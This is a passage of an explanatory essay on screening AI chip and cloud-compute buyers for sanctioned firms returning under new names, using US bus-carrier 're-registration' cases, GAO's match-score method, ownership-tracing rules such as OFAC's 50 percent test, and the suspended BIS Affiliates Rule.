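# Know-your-customer screening of compute buyers and new AI developers for past sanctions or enforcement evasion

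## The problem of the sanctioned firm that returns under a new name

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a business or regulator takes to identify a customer, verify the identity and judge the risk of serving them, both before the relationship begins and for as long as it lasts. Banks have done this for decades. Governments now want companies that sell AI chips or rent out computing power to do something similar, and a regulator faces much the same task when a new AI developer appears. It is especially hard to catch a company that looks new but belongs to people whose earlier firm (the predecessor) was fined, barred or shut down by a government. Such a company is a re-registered firm, which American trucking regulators call a chameleon carrier and insolvency lawyers call a phoenix company. Screening of compute buyers is too recent to have much of a record, so most of the evidence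 comes from older industries, including long-distance buses.

On 8 August 2008, a chartered coach carrying 55 passengers from a Houston church to a religious festival in Missouri crashed near Sherman, Texas, killing 17 of them. Its right front tyre failed, and the coach went through a bridge railing and fell about eight feet. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Motorcoach Run-Off-The-Bridge and Rollover* attributes the crash to a tyre that had run too long at low pressure.

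Iguala BusMex operated the coach. Its owner also owned Angel Tours, a six-bus operator at the same address. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates interstate trucks and buses, had ordered Angel Tours off the road on 23 June, less than seven weeks before the crash. The NTSB's full crash report describes the sequence of events. FMCSA inspectors reviewed Angel Tours on 1 May and found, among many other problems, that it put drivers to work before their drug test results came back and did not make them write up vehicle inspections. The company had 45 days to submit a plan for fixing these problems. It missed the deadline and sent a plan the day after the shutdown order, but FMCSA rejected it. On 27 July the owner applied for permission to operate as Iguala BusMex.

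*Motor Carrier Safety* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found that two missing items stood in the way of that application, and that the shutdown order did not. The missing items were proof of insurance and a process agent, meaning someone to accept court papers on the company's behalf. At that time, a barred carrier could apply online with the same name, address, phone number and officers as before, and FMCSA had no procedure for noticing, according to GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012).

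On the night of the crash, the regulator had not licensed the firm it had just banned under its new name, Iguala BusMex. The application was still pending, but the buses were already running. A good screen would have refused the application, yet the coach might still have left Houston. A licence check works only if the applicant cannot start work without the licence. Buyers of AI chips depend on a supplier to hand over the chips or the login, and the supplier can refuse.

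### Why the penalty does not stick

Shutdown orders and fines apply to a legal entity. A bus company's value lies in its drivers, vehicles, routes and customers, and its owner can move all of these to another legal entity with some paperwork.

One of GAO's 2009 cases illustrates the incentives for evasion. FMCSA inspected a Texas coach company in February 2008, rated it unsatisfactory and later fined it $143,000. The owner registered a new company 13 days before the shutdown order was to take effect. According to figures GAO gave in 2012, the fine for evading the regulations was $200 to $500 for a first violation.

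A rough calculation shows how lopsided this is. Call the old fine F, the extra penalty for evasion L, and the chance of getting caught p. An owner who stays put pays F. An owner who re-registers pays nothing if it works and F + L if it doesn't, because FMCSA can charge a proven successor with its predecessor's unpaid fines. The average cost of re-registering is therefore p(F + L), and it is the cheaper choice whenever

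p < F / (F + L)

With F at $143,000 and L at $500, FMCSA would have to catch about 99.7% of dishonest firms before honesty became the cheaper option. If L were as large as F, catching half would be enough.

This leaves out several factors. Setting up the new company costs money, and a well-known old name may be worth keeping. But an owner who keeps the old company also loses business during the shutdown and has to pay for the repairs. FMCSA could also impose heavier penalties on proven chameleons than the basic evasion fine. Still, where the penalty for evasion is small compared with the penalty being evaded, nearly all the deterrence has to come from detection.

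FMCSA ordered roughly 220 coach companies off the road in fiscal years 2007 and 2008, and GAO found 20 companies that had probably re-registered. All 20 had links to companies that FMCSA had fined for safety problems shortly before shutting them down. The auditors managed to interview six of the owners, none of whom said they had opened a new company to get round the order.

### Three routes back

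Re-registration is only one way for a sanctioned firm to get back into business. There are two others, and they leave different evidence behind.

In the first route, the same people set up a new company. The evidence is the shared people and assets, which the owner is trying to keep. When FMCSA looked at Angel Tours and Iguala BusMex after the crash, it found that they had the same bus routes, customers, buses, drivers, site and owner. The 2009 GAO report describes other cases. One owner registered the new firm in her daughter's name. Another ran a new coach business out of a shop in Los Angeles, with the old company's brochures and business cards still on the counter. FMCSA had given that new business a satisfactory rating, and FMCSA officials said they did not know of any connection with the old one.

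In the second case, the sanctioned firm stays in place and buys through an affiliate, a separate company linked to it by ownership or control. An affiliate may be many years old, with its own offices and staff, so comparing phone numbers and addresses will probably turn up nothing. The seller can find the link in ownership records, if it can get them. American chip controls already depend on this link. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the limits on exporting certain advanced chips cover companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5 (the countries under a US arms embargo), and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The limits therefore cover a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group.

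The third route is the front company, which buys in its own name for a hidden customer. It may share no owner, director or telephone number with the firm it serves. If anything gives it away, it is that its business makes no sense. For example, a two-month-old trading company with no data centre and no history in computing might order AI servers by the rack. Every document it supplies may be genuine, so the seller will only see the problem by asking what the servers are for and considering whether the answer is believable.

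The owner of Angel Tours also tried something close to this. The NTSB describes an unsigned lease that began on 28 June, five days after the shutdown, under which he was to supply buses to another carrier, Liberty Charters and Tours. Liberty's owner had agreed to let him use Liberty's operating authority. FMCSA (2008) then barred Liberty from running buses connected with him. Liberty was a working bus company, so this is an imperfect example of a front, but one small operator still used two of the three routes in a single summer. A check that only compares new applicants with old firms would have missed this arrangement because Liberty was not a new applicant.

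### What a KYC check does, and what a list check misses

Know-your-customer (KYC) screening comes from banking. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) describe its spread to computing and note that many countries require banks to vet their customers and report suspicious transactions to combat money laundering and terrorist financing.

1. Identify. The bank collects the customer's name, address and registration details. For a company it also asks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whoever is named on its papers.
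2. Verify. It compares these answers with something the customer did not write, such as a passport or a public company register.
3. Assess the risk. It asks what the customer does, where the money comes from, whether the people involved have a record, and whether the whole thing hangs together.
4. Monitor. It watches whether the customer goes on behaving as described, and looks again when something changes.

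Iguala BusMex could have passed the first two steps because it was a real company with a real address. Its predecessor matters only at the third step, and only if the checker looks for one.

The simplest way to check for a bad record is to compare the customer's name with a list. Governments publish sanctions lists of people and companies that their citizens and businesses may not deal with, or may deal with only under restrictions. They also publish export control lists, of which the most important for AI chips is the Entity List. It is kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and it names parties to whom controlled goods may not be exported without a licence. A seller runs each new customer's name through screening software, and the sale proceeds if the software finds no match.

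Checking a buyer's name against sanctions lists works when a sanctioned firm keeps its name, but it can miss one that returns under a new name. An official has to learn of a company before listing it, and a company formed last week has done nothing for an official to learn about. A clean result means that no government has listed the name, and the seller learns very little from it about who is behind the company.

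Better matching software helps with part of this problem. According to GAO, FMCSA was upgrading its system by 2009 so that "Maple Ln." would match "Maple Lane". This kind of matching catches typing errors and simple disguises, but not the Texas company with the $143,000 fine, whose new name was the Spanish translation of the old one, or the owner who put the business in her daughter's name.

Exact matching does badly in the Sherman case. GAO's auditors linked the two companies through two shared drivers. The companies also had the same address, but one record left out the "RD" in the street name, so a computer search for identical entries would have missed it. FMCSA had given GAO data on drivers only where there had been an accident or an inspection. The NTSB found no roadside inspections on file for Iguala BusMex, so the match that exposed the company probably existed only because the company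 had crashed.

After Sherman, FMCSA started comparing much more than names. *FMCSA's Programs Related to Bus Operations* (Hill, 2008), the agency head's testimony to the Senate, lists addresses, phone numbers, e-mail addresses, vehicles, drivers and insurance policies. GAO later reduced such comparisons to a match score, which measures how much of an applicant's data agrees with an earlier firm's.

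### Buying chips and renting them

A company that wants a large amount of computing power for AI can buy the chips or rent them. Who can check the company depends on whether it buys or rents.

A chip often changes hands several times, going from the designer to a server maker, perhaps through a distributor, and on to whoever installs it. Each seller can check its own buyer but doesn't automatically know who that buyer's customer is, which is why front companies are useful. Once the servers have left the warehouse, the seller has little left to withhold, so the first three steps of KYC have to be right on the day of the sale, and the fourth is hard to do at all.

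When a customer rents chips, the chips stay in a data centre and the customer uses them over a network, which export lawyers call remote access. The operator of the data centre, usually a cloud provider, has an account holder, a stream of payments and a record of how much computing the customer uses. It can also cut the customer off if it later finds that it should not have accepted them. In this respect, a cloud provider is much more like a bank than a chip seller is.

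Allison and Triolo point out that cloud companies routinely collect names and addresses and can tell when a customer is using a lot of capacity, but would probably have to take the customer's word for details such as how it tests its models. Some customers also buy through resellers, which bundle and resell a provider's capacity and deal with the customer directly. When Allison and Triolo wrote, three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. Checking would be simpler if evaders had to use one of these three, but they can also use the providers that make up the remaining third.

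The chip's original seller can check the data centre that buys from it but has no direct dealings with the data centre's tenants. This mattered for several years because companies headquartered in China, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, appeared to be able to rent time on them in other countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In November 2026 BIS (2026) released a rule aimed at this practice. Under the rule, BIS expects sellers to keep records of a data centre's own KYC checks, as lawyers explain in the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

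### Recall and precision

Whoever does the checking, the results can be judged by recall and precision. Recall is the share of all evaders that the screen flags, and precision is the share of flagged applicants who are evaders. If 10,000 firms apply, 100 of them are evaders, and the screen flags 200 firms of which 80 are evaders, then recall is 80% (80 out of 100) and precision is 40% (80 out of 200).

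Recall and precision are each easy to improve if the other doesn't matter. Flagging all 10,000 applicants gives perfect recall and a precision of 1%. Screening is difficult because honest firms also change their identity. GAO mentions divorce, death, relocation and new business opportunities as ordinary reasons for a carrier to reincorporate or change hands. Unrelated firms can also pick the same name, and a new carrier can buy a used bus from a bad one. Looser matching flags more evaders, but also more honest firms. A method can also do badly on both measures. FMCSA staff told GAO that an early scoring method often linked unrelated carriers and missed related ones, and the agency dropped it in November 2011.

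If the screen is the only way to catch re-registered firms, p in the fines calculation cannot be higher than the screen's recall, and it will be lower if some flagged firms persuade the screener to let them through.

Recall is also harder to measure than precision. An agency can estimate precision by investigating the firms it flagged and counting how many are evaders. To estimate recall, it needs to know how many evaders it did not flag. GAO reported that FMCSA had no such figure because getting one would have required investigating tens of thousands of new applicants a year and then taking some of them through a legal process.

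## Finding out who owns and controls an applicant

A seller cannot recognise an affiliate of a sanctioned firm without knowing who owns the applicant. An applicant has little reason to volunteer the name of an owner whose involvement would stop the sale. The seller therefore asks for the owners' names, looks for independent ownership records, and repeats this for every company further up the ownership chain.

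### Tracing the owners

Suppose a Singapore company, C, wants to buy a few hundred AI servers. The seller starts by asking C to declare its directors, shareholders and beneficial owners. How much C has to reveal depends on how the seller words the question. The US reporting rules define a beneficial owner as a person who exercises substantial control over a company or owns or controls at least 25% of it, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule* (2026). If the seller uses that definition, three sanctioned shareholders with 17% each could together own 51% of C without C having to name any of them as a 25% owner. To add up their stakes, the seller would need to ask for the whole shareholder list.

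The seller then has to verify the declaration, and some documents look more independent than they are. For example, British private companies must keep their own list of shareholders, so a copy of that list is only the company's own statement of who its shareholders are. Since January 2026, companies can no longer choose to keep the list at the public registrar instead, as Mondaq's *Confirmation Of Delays In IDV Rollout And Software-only Filing Of Accounts* (2026) explains.

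If one of a company's shareholders is another company, the seller also has to find out who owns and controls that shareholder, perhaps using a different kind of register in another country. The seller repeats this until every branch of ownership ends in a person or an entity with no owner, such as a government. The seller screens each name along the way, since a firm on a restricted-party list could be anywhere in the chain.

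Screeners often can't trace an applicant's ownership back to the person who controls it. A nominee holds shares in their own name on behalf of somebody else. The coach operator who registered her new firm in her daughter's name did something very similar, and the daughter would have passed a passport check. In a trust, a trustee holds the shares for the benefit of other people, so the share register shows the trustee. Both kinds of entry can be legally correct and still not lead to the person who owns or controls the company, because the agreement behind them is private. In other cases the country's register is closed to outsiders, or the registrar accepts whatever companies file without checking it.

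### How far to trust company registers

The United States briefly tried to build a national record of company ownership. Under the Corporate Transparency Act, companies had to disclose their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. The act became law in January 2021 to stop people from laundering money through anonymous shell companies, and reporting began in January 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

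In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Mayer Brown's *End Of The Road* (2025) notes that FinCEN estimated this would cut the number of entities that have to report from more than 32 million to about 20,000. In August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information US persons had already filed. Only companies formed abroad and registered to do business in the United States still have to report, and only about their non-American owners. Foley Hoag's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Eliminating Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements For U.S. Companies* (2026) points out that a foreign owner can avoid reporting by forming an American company.

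FinCEN's reasons for the rollback included privacy and the burden on business. National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) explains that banks must still check ownership themselves. The Act required companies to report to FinCEN rather than to the public, so the change probably hurts investigators more than it hurts chip sellers. Still, sellers now have one less reason to think that anyone has recorded who owns an American buyer.

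The United Kingdom is moving in the opposite direction. Since 18 November 2025 its registrar, Companies House, has required company directors and "people with significant control", its term for beneficial owners, to prove their identity. Most do so with a selfie that software compares with their photo ID, and they then receive a personal code to use for every company role they hold, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House claims early success in IDV process, corporate records cleanup*. The code could help identify re-registered firms, since it links a person's roles even if their name or address is spelled differently.

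A year later, 88.1% of companies had met the requirement and Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). An appointment is a role, and one person may hold several, according to Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026).

According to the registrar, these checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data and exposed 14,000 wrong addresses for people with significant control. That is about six corrections for every thousand verified appointments. This low rate is limited evidence that the register is accurate, because it covers only mistakes found when people proved who they were. A nominee with a genuine passport produces no correction, and the count leaves out people who have not verified, who seem more likely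 to have something to hide.

Other figures from Companies House suggest that abuse is common. Between April and October 2026 it took over 138,000 actions against abuse, affecting 73,000 corporate bodies, and its improved detection has stopped more than 2,700 suspicious incorporations. These figures don't measure how accurately the register records ownership. Measuring that would require investigating who really owns each company in a random sample and comparing the findings with the register.

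The British checks also do not yet apply to companies that control other companies or act as their directors. Companies House says it will extend the checks to them "at a later date". If C were British and B controlled it, nobody would have verified the link the seller most needs to follow. Mondaq's *UK Government Publishes Updated ECCTA Transition Plan* (2026) reports two more delays. Identity checks on people who file documents for companies will not start before November 2027, and Companies House does not expect to be able to reject documents from disqualified directors before the end of 2026.

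The first three directors convicted of identity verification offences were fined between £80 and £307, according to Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026). One had carried on as a director and verified about nine months late. Fines this small will not worry anyone who is hiding a sanctioned owner. It probably matters more that a company cannot file its annual confirmation statement until all its directors have verified.

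### The 50 percent rule

Once the seller has a chart of owners, it needs a rule for how large a listed firm's stake must be to matter. The most widely used rule comes from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US financial sanctions and calls the parties on its sanctions list "blocked". OFAC also treats an unlisted company as blocked if one or more blocked parties together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly.

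The rule works from the top of the ownership chart downwards:

1. Put every listed party in a restricted group.
2. Add any company in which members of the group together own at least 50%.
3. Repeat step 2, counting the stakes of the new members in full, until no more companies join.

Suppose listed firm A owns 50% of B, and B owns 50% of C. B joins the group because A owns half of it. B's stake in C then counts in full, so C joins too. The rule doesn't consider A's economic share of C, which is the part of C's profits that would reach A if every company paid out all its earnings. That share is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. If C owned half of another company, D, then D would also join, even though A's economic share of D would be 12.5%.

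If A's stake in B is instead 49%, B is outside the group. B's shares in C then don't count, so C is outside the group too, although A's economic share of C falls only from 25% to 24.5%. If A keeps its 50% of B and B cuts its stake in C to 49%, A's economic share of C is again 24.5%, but only C is outside the group.

In an odder example from the law firm Davis Polk, sanctioned firm A owns 49% of B and 40% of C, and B owns the other 60% of C. A's economic share of C is 40% + (0.49 × 60%), or 69.4%. OFAC's rule still doesn't cover C, because A's direct stake in C is below half, and B's stake doesn't count since A owns less than half of B.

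OFAC also adds together the stakes of different sanctioned owners. If two sanctioned firms each hold 25% of a company, OFAC treats that company as sanctioned too, even if the two firms have had no contact with each other. OFAC adopted this reading in August 2014, reversing its earlier guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Changes Its Mind on Aggregate SDN Ownership* (2014). Without it, several sanctioned owners could jointly own a company while each stayed below the 50% threshold.

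In this table, A is a listed firm and all the owners it leaves out are unlisted.

| Who owns what | Listed firms' economic share of C | Is B restricted? | Is C restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 50% of C | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| A owns 49% of B; B owns 50% of C | 24.5% | No | No |
| A owns 50% of B; B owns 49% of C | 24.5% | Yes | No |
| A owns 49% of B and 40% of C; B owns 60% of C | 69.4% | No | No |
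| A and a second listed firm own 25% of C each | 50% | No B in this case | Yes |

### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

For most of the Entity List's history, BIS used a "legally distinct" standard, under which a listed firm's restrictions covered its branches in the same country but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS had to list each subsidiary by name to restrict it, and the listed firm could then form another. BIS described this problem in the Federal Register (2025) when it introduced the Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule applied OFAC's 50% test to the Entity List, so that any foreign company owned 50% or more by listed entities would face the same restrictions as those owners. If the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest would apply.

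Before the Affiliates Rule, a seller could search the government's consolidated list of restricted parties and find every foreign company that BIS had listed. Under the rule, that list would no longer be complete, and the seller would have to work out who owned its customers. BIS could hold the seller liable even if the seller did not know about the listed owner.

BIS also added a warning sign, Red Flag 29, for sellers who know that a listed firm owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much. Before shipping, the seller has to determine the share, get a licence, or find an exception that applies. It is less clear what a seller should do when the ownership register is closed and the seller never learns of a listed owner. Red Flag 29 doesn't apply in that case, but the seller has still broken the rule if a listed firm turns out to own half the customer. A cautious seller would probably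 treat gaps in the ownership chart as a reason not to ship.

The Affiliates Rule does not cover American companies, even ones that a listed firm owns outright, and FinCEN no longer requires American companies to report who owns them. A listed firm could therefore own an American company that appears on no list and is subject to neither requirement. The American company would still need a licence to export controlled chips to its parent.

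The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. The United States and China agreed a trade truce on 30 October 2025, under which the United States suspended the rule and China suspended its restrictions on rare earth exports, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) removed every change the rule had made, including Red Flag 29, from 10 November 2025, and provided for them all to return automatically a year later.

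They did not return, because the two governments extended the truce in September 2026 and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then issued a second notice. That notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), took effect on 9 November 2026, the day the first suspension was due to end, and keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027. According to National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026), the rule's return may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy.

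As of December 2026, the legally distinct standard therefore applies again. Under the Entity List alone, a listed firm's separately incorporated subsidiary can buy goods that its parent cannot, unless BIS has listed the subsidiary too. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) notes that sellers still have their existing due diligence duties. OFAC's 50 percent rule also still applies to parties OFAC has blocked. The headquarters test for buyers of advanced AI chips remains in force, and BIS extended it to data centre customers in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A seller needs to trace the ownership chain for that test as well, to find the ultimate parent.

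### Why control needs its own test

Ownership and control usually go together, but a lawyer can easily separate them. Suppose listed firm A holds 10 of company C's 100 shares. Each of A's shares carries ten votes, while the other 90 carry one vote each. A owns 10% of C but has 100 of its 190 votes, or about 53%, which is enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote. A could get much the same result without special shares by lending C most of its money on condition that A picks the board.

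The Affiliates Rule would not cover C in either case. BIS confirmed in its FAQs that the rule concerns ownership only, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Expands Entity List End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) reports. In the same FAQs, BIS treats a large minority stake or a shared board member as a red flag, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule*.

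A control check uses different evidence from an ownership check. The seller wants to know who appoints the directors, who can veto the budget, who lent the money and, if the applicant is buying AI servers, who will decide what runs on them. Much of this is in shareholder agreements and loan contracts, which the seller will see only if the applicant shares them.

Owners can also lack control. Two listed firms that each own 25% of C may have no say in how it is run if a single unlisted shareholder owns the other half and appoints the management. BIS allowed for some cases like this by issuing a temporary licence that covered certain joint ventures with partners from the United States and other favoured countries, and by letting affiliates apply for an exclusion.

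### Where to draw the line

The main arguments for a fixed percentage are low cost and certainty. Given an accurate ownership chart, the 50% test takes only simple arithmetic, and two sellers using the same chart will reach the same answer. Certainty is important because BIS can penalise a seller for an honest mistake. BIS chose 50% partly because many exporters already made the same calculation for OFAC. It expected the rule to generate about 245 extra licence applications a year, not counting the time sellers would spend tracing owners or the sales they would abandon.

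Evaders can also calculate ownership shares and arrange their holdings to avoid the restrictions. In the worked example, A can free both B and C from the restrictions by selling 1% of B. In the Davis Polk structure, A still keeps more than two-thirds of C's profits.

BIS asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. At 25%, a listed firm that now owns half of a company would have to sell more than a quarter of the company to fall below the threshold. The firm would give up real money and influence if it sold to an independent buyer, but very little if the buyer were its nominee, and it could use a nominee in the same way at 10%. So a lower threshold makes the rule harder to escape mainly for owners who really give up their shares. It also restricts more companies that have a listed firm only as a minority investor, and it makes every ownership check longer.

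A control test could in principle cover the Davis Polk structure, the shares with extra votes and the nominee, but it depends on judgement. Two careful sellers could look at the same board and disagree about who controls the company, and an applicant could not be sure in advance how a seller would decide. Sellers facing strict liability would probably turn away many honest customers to be safe.

The BIS rule set a firm line at 50% ownership and made signs of control below that line a reason for further checks. The committee that manages the Entity List kept its power to add a company below 50% by name. This looks sensible for private sellers, since they get a clear prohibition and the harder judgements can go to the government. A regulator that issues licences can more easily use a full control test, because it can demand documents and hear from the applicant before deciding.

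### Sister companies

All of these ownership tests check whether a sanctioned party is among the applicant's owners. They catch subsidiaries, but a re-registered firm is usually not a subsidiary of its predecessor. The same man owned Angel Tours and Iguala BusMex, but as far as the crash investigators' account shows, Angel Tours owned no part of Iguala BusMex. If FMCSA had applied a 50% rule to the companies it had shut down, Iguala BusMex would have passed.

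The Entity List has the same weakness when it names a company but not the people behind it. If an unlisted person owns listed firm A and sets up a new company N, the Affiliates Rule would not cover N, because A owns no part of it. BIS did advise caution with the parent companies of listed firms, and it has a separate "related persons" procedure for denial orders, another kind of export restriction. But a seller who wants to catch N has to trace its ownership to a person, then find out which other companies that person has owned or run and what happened to those companies.

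## Matching new applicants against sanctioned firms

Besides tracing who controls an applicant, a regulator that has shut firms down can search its own files for an old firm that resembles the new one. FMCSA is the best-documented case, mainly because GAO built a matching method for it in 2012, ran the method on six years of applications and published the details.

FMCSA had compared applicants with earlier carriers by computer since the Sherman crash, but only bus companies and household movers, which made up about 2% of the roughly 66,000 firms that applied in 2010. It lacked the staff to investigate the other applicants. GAO wanted to show that a computer could pick a manageable number of suspicious firms from all applicants. Its method flags an applicant if the registration data match those of an earlier carrier and that carrier meets the motive criterion, meaning it had something to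 escape, such as a fine or a shutdown order.

### The match score

GAO's analysts compared every carrier that applied between 2005 and 2010 with every carrier that had registered since June 1974. They first standardised the spelling of addresses and company names, and removed entries such as "unknown" and "none", which would have linked many unrelated carriers. They considered eleven fields and kept seven, including the employer identification number (a company's tax number) and the Dun & Bradstreet number (a nine-digit commercial code for a business location).

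The formula is:

match score = (company name × officer name) + 2 × (social security number) + 2 × (employer number) + 2 × (Dun & Bradstreet number) + phone + 0.5 × (address)

Each field scores 1 if the two carriers match on it and 0 if they don't. GAO multiplied the scores for company name and officer name, so they add a point only when both match. If an applicant matched several earlier carriers, GAO kept only the strongest match.

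GAO chose the weights after talking to federal and state officials and counting how often pairs of carriers matched on each field.

| Field | Matching pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 10,032,429 | 0.5 |
| Company name | 3,073,264 | 1, only if the officer also matches |
| Officer name | 251,337 | 1, only if the company name also matches |
| Dun & Bradstreet number | 909 | 2 |
| Employer number | 231 | 2 |
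| Social security number | 201 | 2 |

Ten million pairs of carriers share an address, and only a tiny fraction can involve evasion, so a shared address is weak evidence. Employer numbers are supposed to be unique, and only 231 pairs share one, so a shared number is hard to explain as a coincidence.

A new legal entity normally gets a new employer number, so re-registering a firm is usually enough to prevent a match on that number. The fields that add the most points to a match score are therefore often the ones an evader has already changed.

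### Scoring some applicants

A careless owner might open a new company but keep the old company name, officer, social security number and phone. The names together add 1 point, the social security number 2 and the phone 1, for a score of 4. A more careful owner who changes everything except the phone and address scores 1.5.

GAO's 2009 report listed what each of its 20 suspect bus companies had in common with an earlier company, so the 2012 formula can be tried on real cases. The table shows three of these cases below the two invented owners.

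| Applicant | What matches the earlier firm | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| Careless owner | Company name, officer, social security number, phone | 4 |
| Careful owner | Phone, address | 1.5 |
| Texas company whose predecessor owed $143,000 | Phone, address, officer | 1.5 |
| Iguala BusMex | Address, two drivers | 0.5 |
| A California company | Five drivers, six vehicles | 0 |

An officer match is worth nothing without a company-name match, so the Texas owner avoided the point for the officer's name by translating the company's name into Spanish. For the same reason, Iguala BusMex gets only half a point, even though the same man owned both companies. The formula would not have flagged it, although its crash led FMCSA to start screening. The California company scores nothing, even though it kept most of what makes up a bus company.

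Matching on drivers and vehicles would have exposed both low scorers, but these were among the fields GAO dropped. FMCSA did not ask applicants to list their vehicles, and a firm that has not started work has no accident or inspection records to supply the missing information.

GAO set the threshold at 1.5, which is the score of both the careful owner and the Texas company, and it is unclear whether that is high enough to be flagged. GAO wrote that a score had to exceed 1.5. FMCSA's *The Implementation of a Risk-Based Vetting Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers* (2013), a report to Congress on its own version of the screen, gives the rule as "1.5 or greater" in one place and as more than 1.5 in another.

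A large share of the matches score exactly 1.5, so the total depends heavily on whether a threshold of 1.5 includes them. Among earlier carriers with a motive, GAO counted 2,598 that matched a 2009 applicant at a threshold of 1.0, 1,198 at 1.5 and 79 at 2.0. Scores rise in steps of 0.5. If these figures count scores at or above each threshold, excluding carriers that scored exactly 1.5 cuts the total from 1,198 to 79. If they count only scores above each threshold, including those carriers raises the total from 1,198 to 2,598.

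### Motive, and how GAO set the threshold

GAO considered an earlier carrier to have a motive if it had filed for bankruptcy, had a crash that killed or injured someone, or received a fine, an out-of-service order, an imminent hazard order, or an unsatisfactory or unfit rating from FMCSA. The event had to come before the new carrier registered. GAO treated all six types of event alike because it had no evidence that any one gave owners a stronger motive than the others.

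The motive criterion removes many innocent matches. GAO describes a 2008 applicant that matched an earlier carrier on six fields, including the employer number and the Dun & Bradstreet number. The two were almost certainly the same business, but GAO did not flag the applicant because the earlier carrier had a clean record.

GAO also used motive to choose the threshold. It had no list of known evaders to test the formula on, so it reasoned as follows. If matches came only from coincidence and honest restructuring, carriers with a bad record should match new applicants about as often as carriers with a clean one. If some matches came from evasion, carriers with a bad record should match more often. GAO therefore calculated a ratio, R:

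R = (share of carriers with a motive that match a new applicant) / (share of carriers without a motive that match one)

| Threshold | R, 2009 applicants | R, 2010 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

R was highest at 1.5 in both years, so GAO chose 1.5. This is a clever way to tune a screen without knowing who the evaders are, but the threshold at which matching and motive are most strongly associated isn't necessarily the one that catches the most evaders. At 1.0, the screen would match about twice as many carriers with a motive, and some of the additional carriers are probably real evaders who kept only their old phone number.

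R also allows a very rough estimate of precision. For 2009, GAO counted 207,146 earlier carriers with a motive, of which 1,198 matched a new applicant at the 1.5 threshold. If they had matched at the same rate as carriers without a motive, there would have been about 470 matches. Evasion might explain the other 728, or 61% of the matches. The same calculation for 2010 gives 54%.

Those percentages are less reliable as estimates because the two groups differ in more than whether they have a bad record. A carrier has to be on the road to have a crash, and FMCSA says that thousands of applicants leave the industry soon after applying. A firm that never bought a truck has little reason to register again, whether honestly or to evade enforcement. This raises R even without evasion, so the true precision could be well below half. Some carriers without a recorded motive are also evaders, which causes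 an error in the other direction.

FMCSA raised this last point when it commented on GAO's method. Owners who habitually change identity can re-register before anyone records a violation, which leaves no motive on file for the old firm. One of GAO's 2009 cases comes close to this. The Houston owner who put her new company in her daughter's name formed it six days before inspectors stopped one of the old company's coaches at the Mexican border. The inspection led to five charges and a fine of $2,380, but it came six days too late to count as a motive. Her match score would probably have been too low as well, because the phone, fax and mobile numbers the companies shared count as a single phone match, worth 1 point.

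GAO replied that its method was meant to find the carriers most likely to be evaders, and that FMCSA should adjust it as investigations produced results. A simple adjustment would be to repeat the comparison some months after registration, when the predecessor may have acquired a record. A chip seller can similarly miss a buyer whose earlier company closed before BIS listed it, and can repeat the check only if it is still dealing with the buyer.

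### What the flags were worth

GAO flagged 1,136 of the 65,631 firms that applied in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. Most of the increase came from more applications, since the flagged share rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. About 94% of the firms flagged from 2005 to 2010 were freight carriers, and FMCSA was screening almost none of them.

GAO flagged 5,640 applicants in 2005–2010. By the end of 2010, 18% of them had been in a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6% of the other applicants. FMCSA had fined 6% of the flagged firms and 2% of the rest.

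This is good evidence that the flag identifies dangerous carriers, and a regulator with few inspectors could use it for that purpose alone. It is much weaker evidence that the flag identifies evaders, because GAO did not investigate the firms it flagged. GAO also did not adjust its percentages for the number of trucks or the miles they covered. An honest buyer who takes over a working trucking business has trucks on the road from the first day, while many of the unflagged applicants never operated. The motive criterion also selects firms linked to carriers that had already crashed, and the same drivers may keep crashing whether or not the owner meant to hide anything.

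The flagged firms looked better than the others on one measure. FMCSA put 7% of them out of service, compared with 11% of the rest, and GAO doesn't explain the difference.

### What happened when people did the checking

Six FMCSA specialists reviewed every application from bus and moving companies, using the computer matches as leads instead of relying on a score. They compared the form with the applicant's website and state company filings, asked local FMCSA offices what they knew, and wrote to the applicant if something looked wrong. The process took from a few weeks to more than two months, and each specialist reviewed about 29 applications a month.

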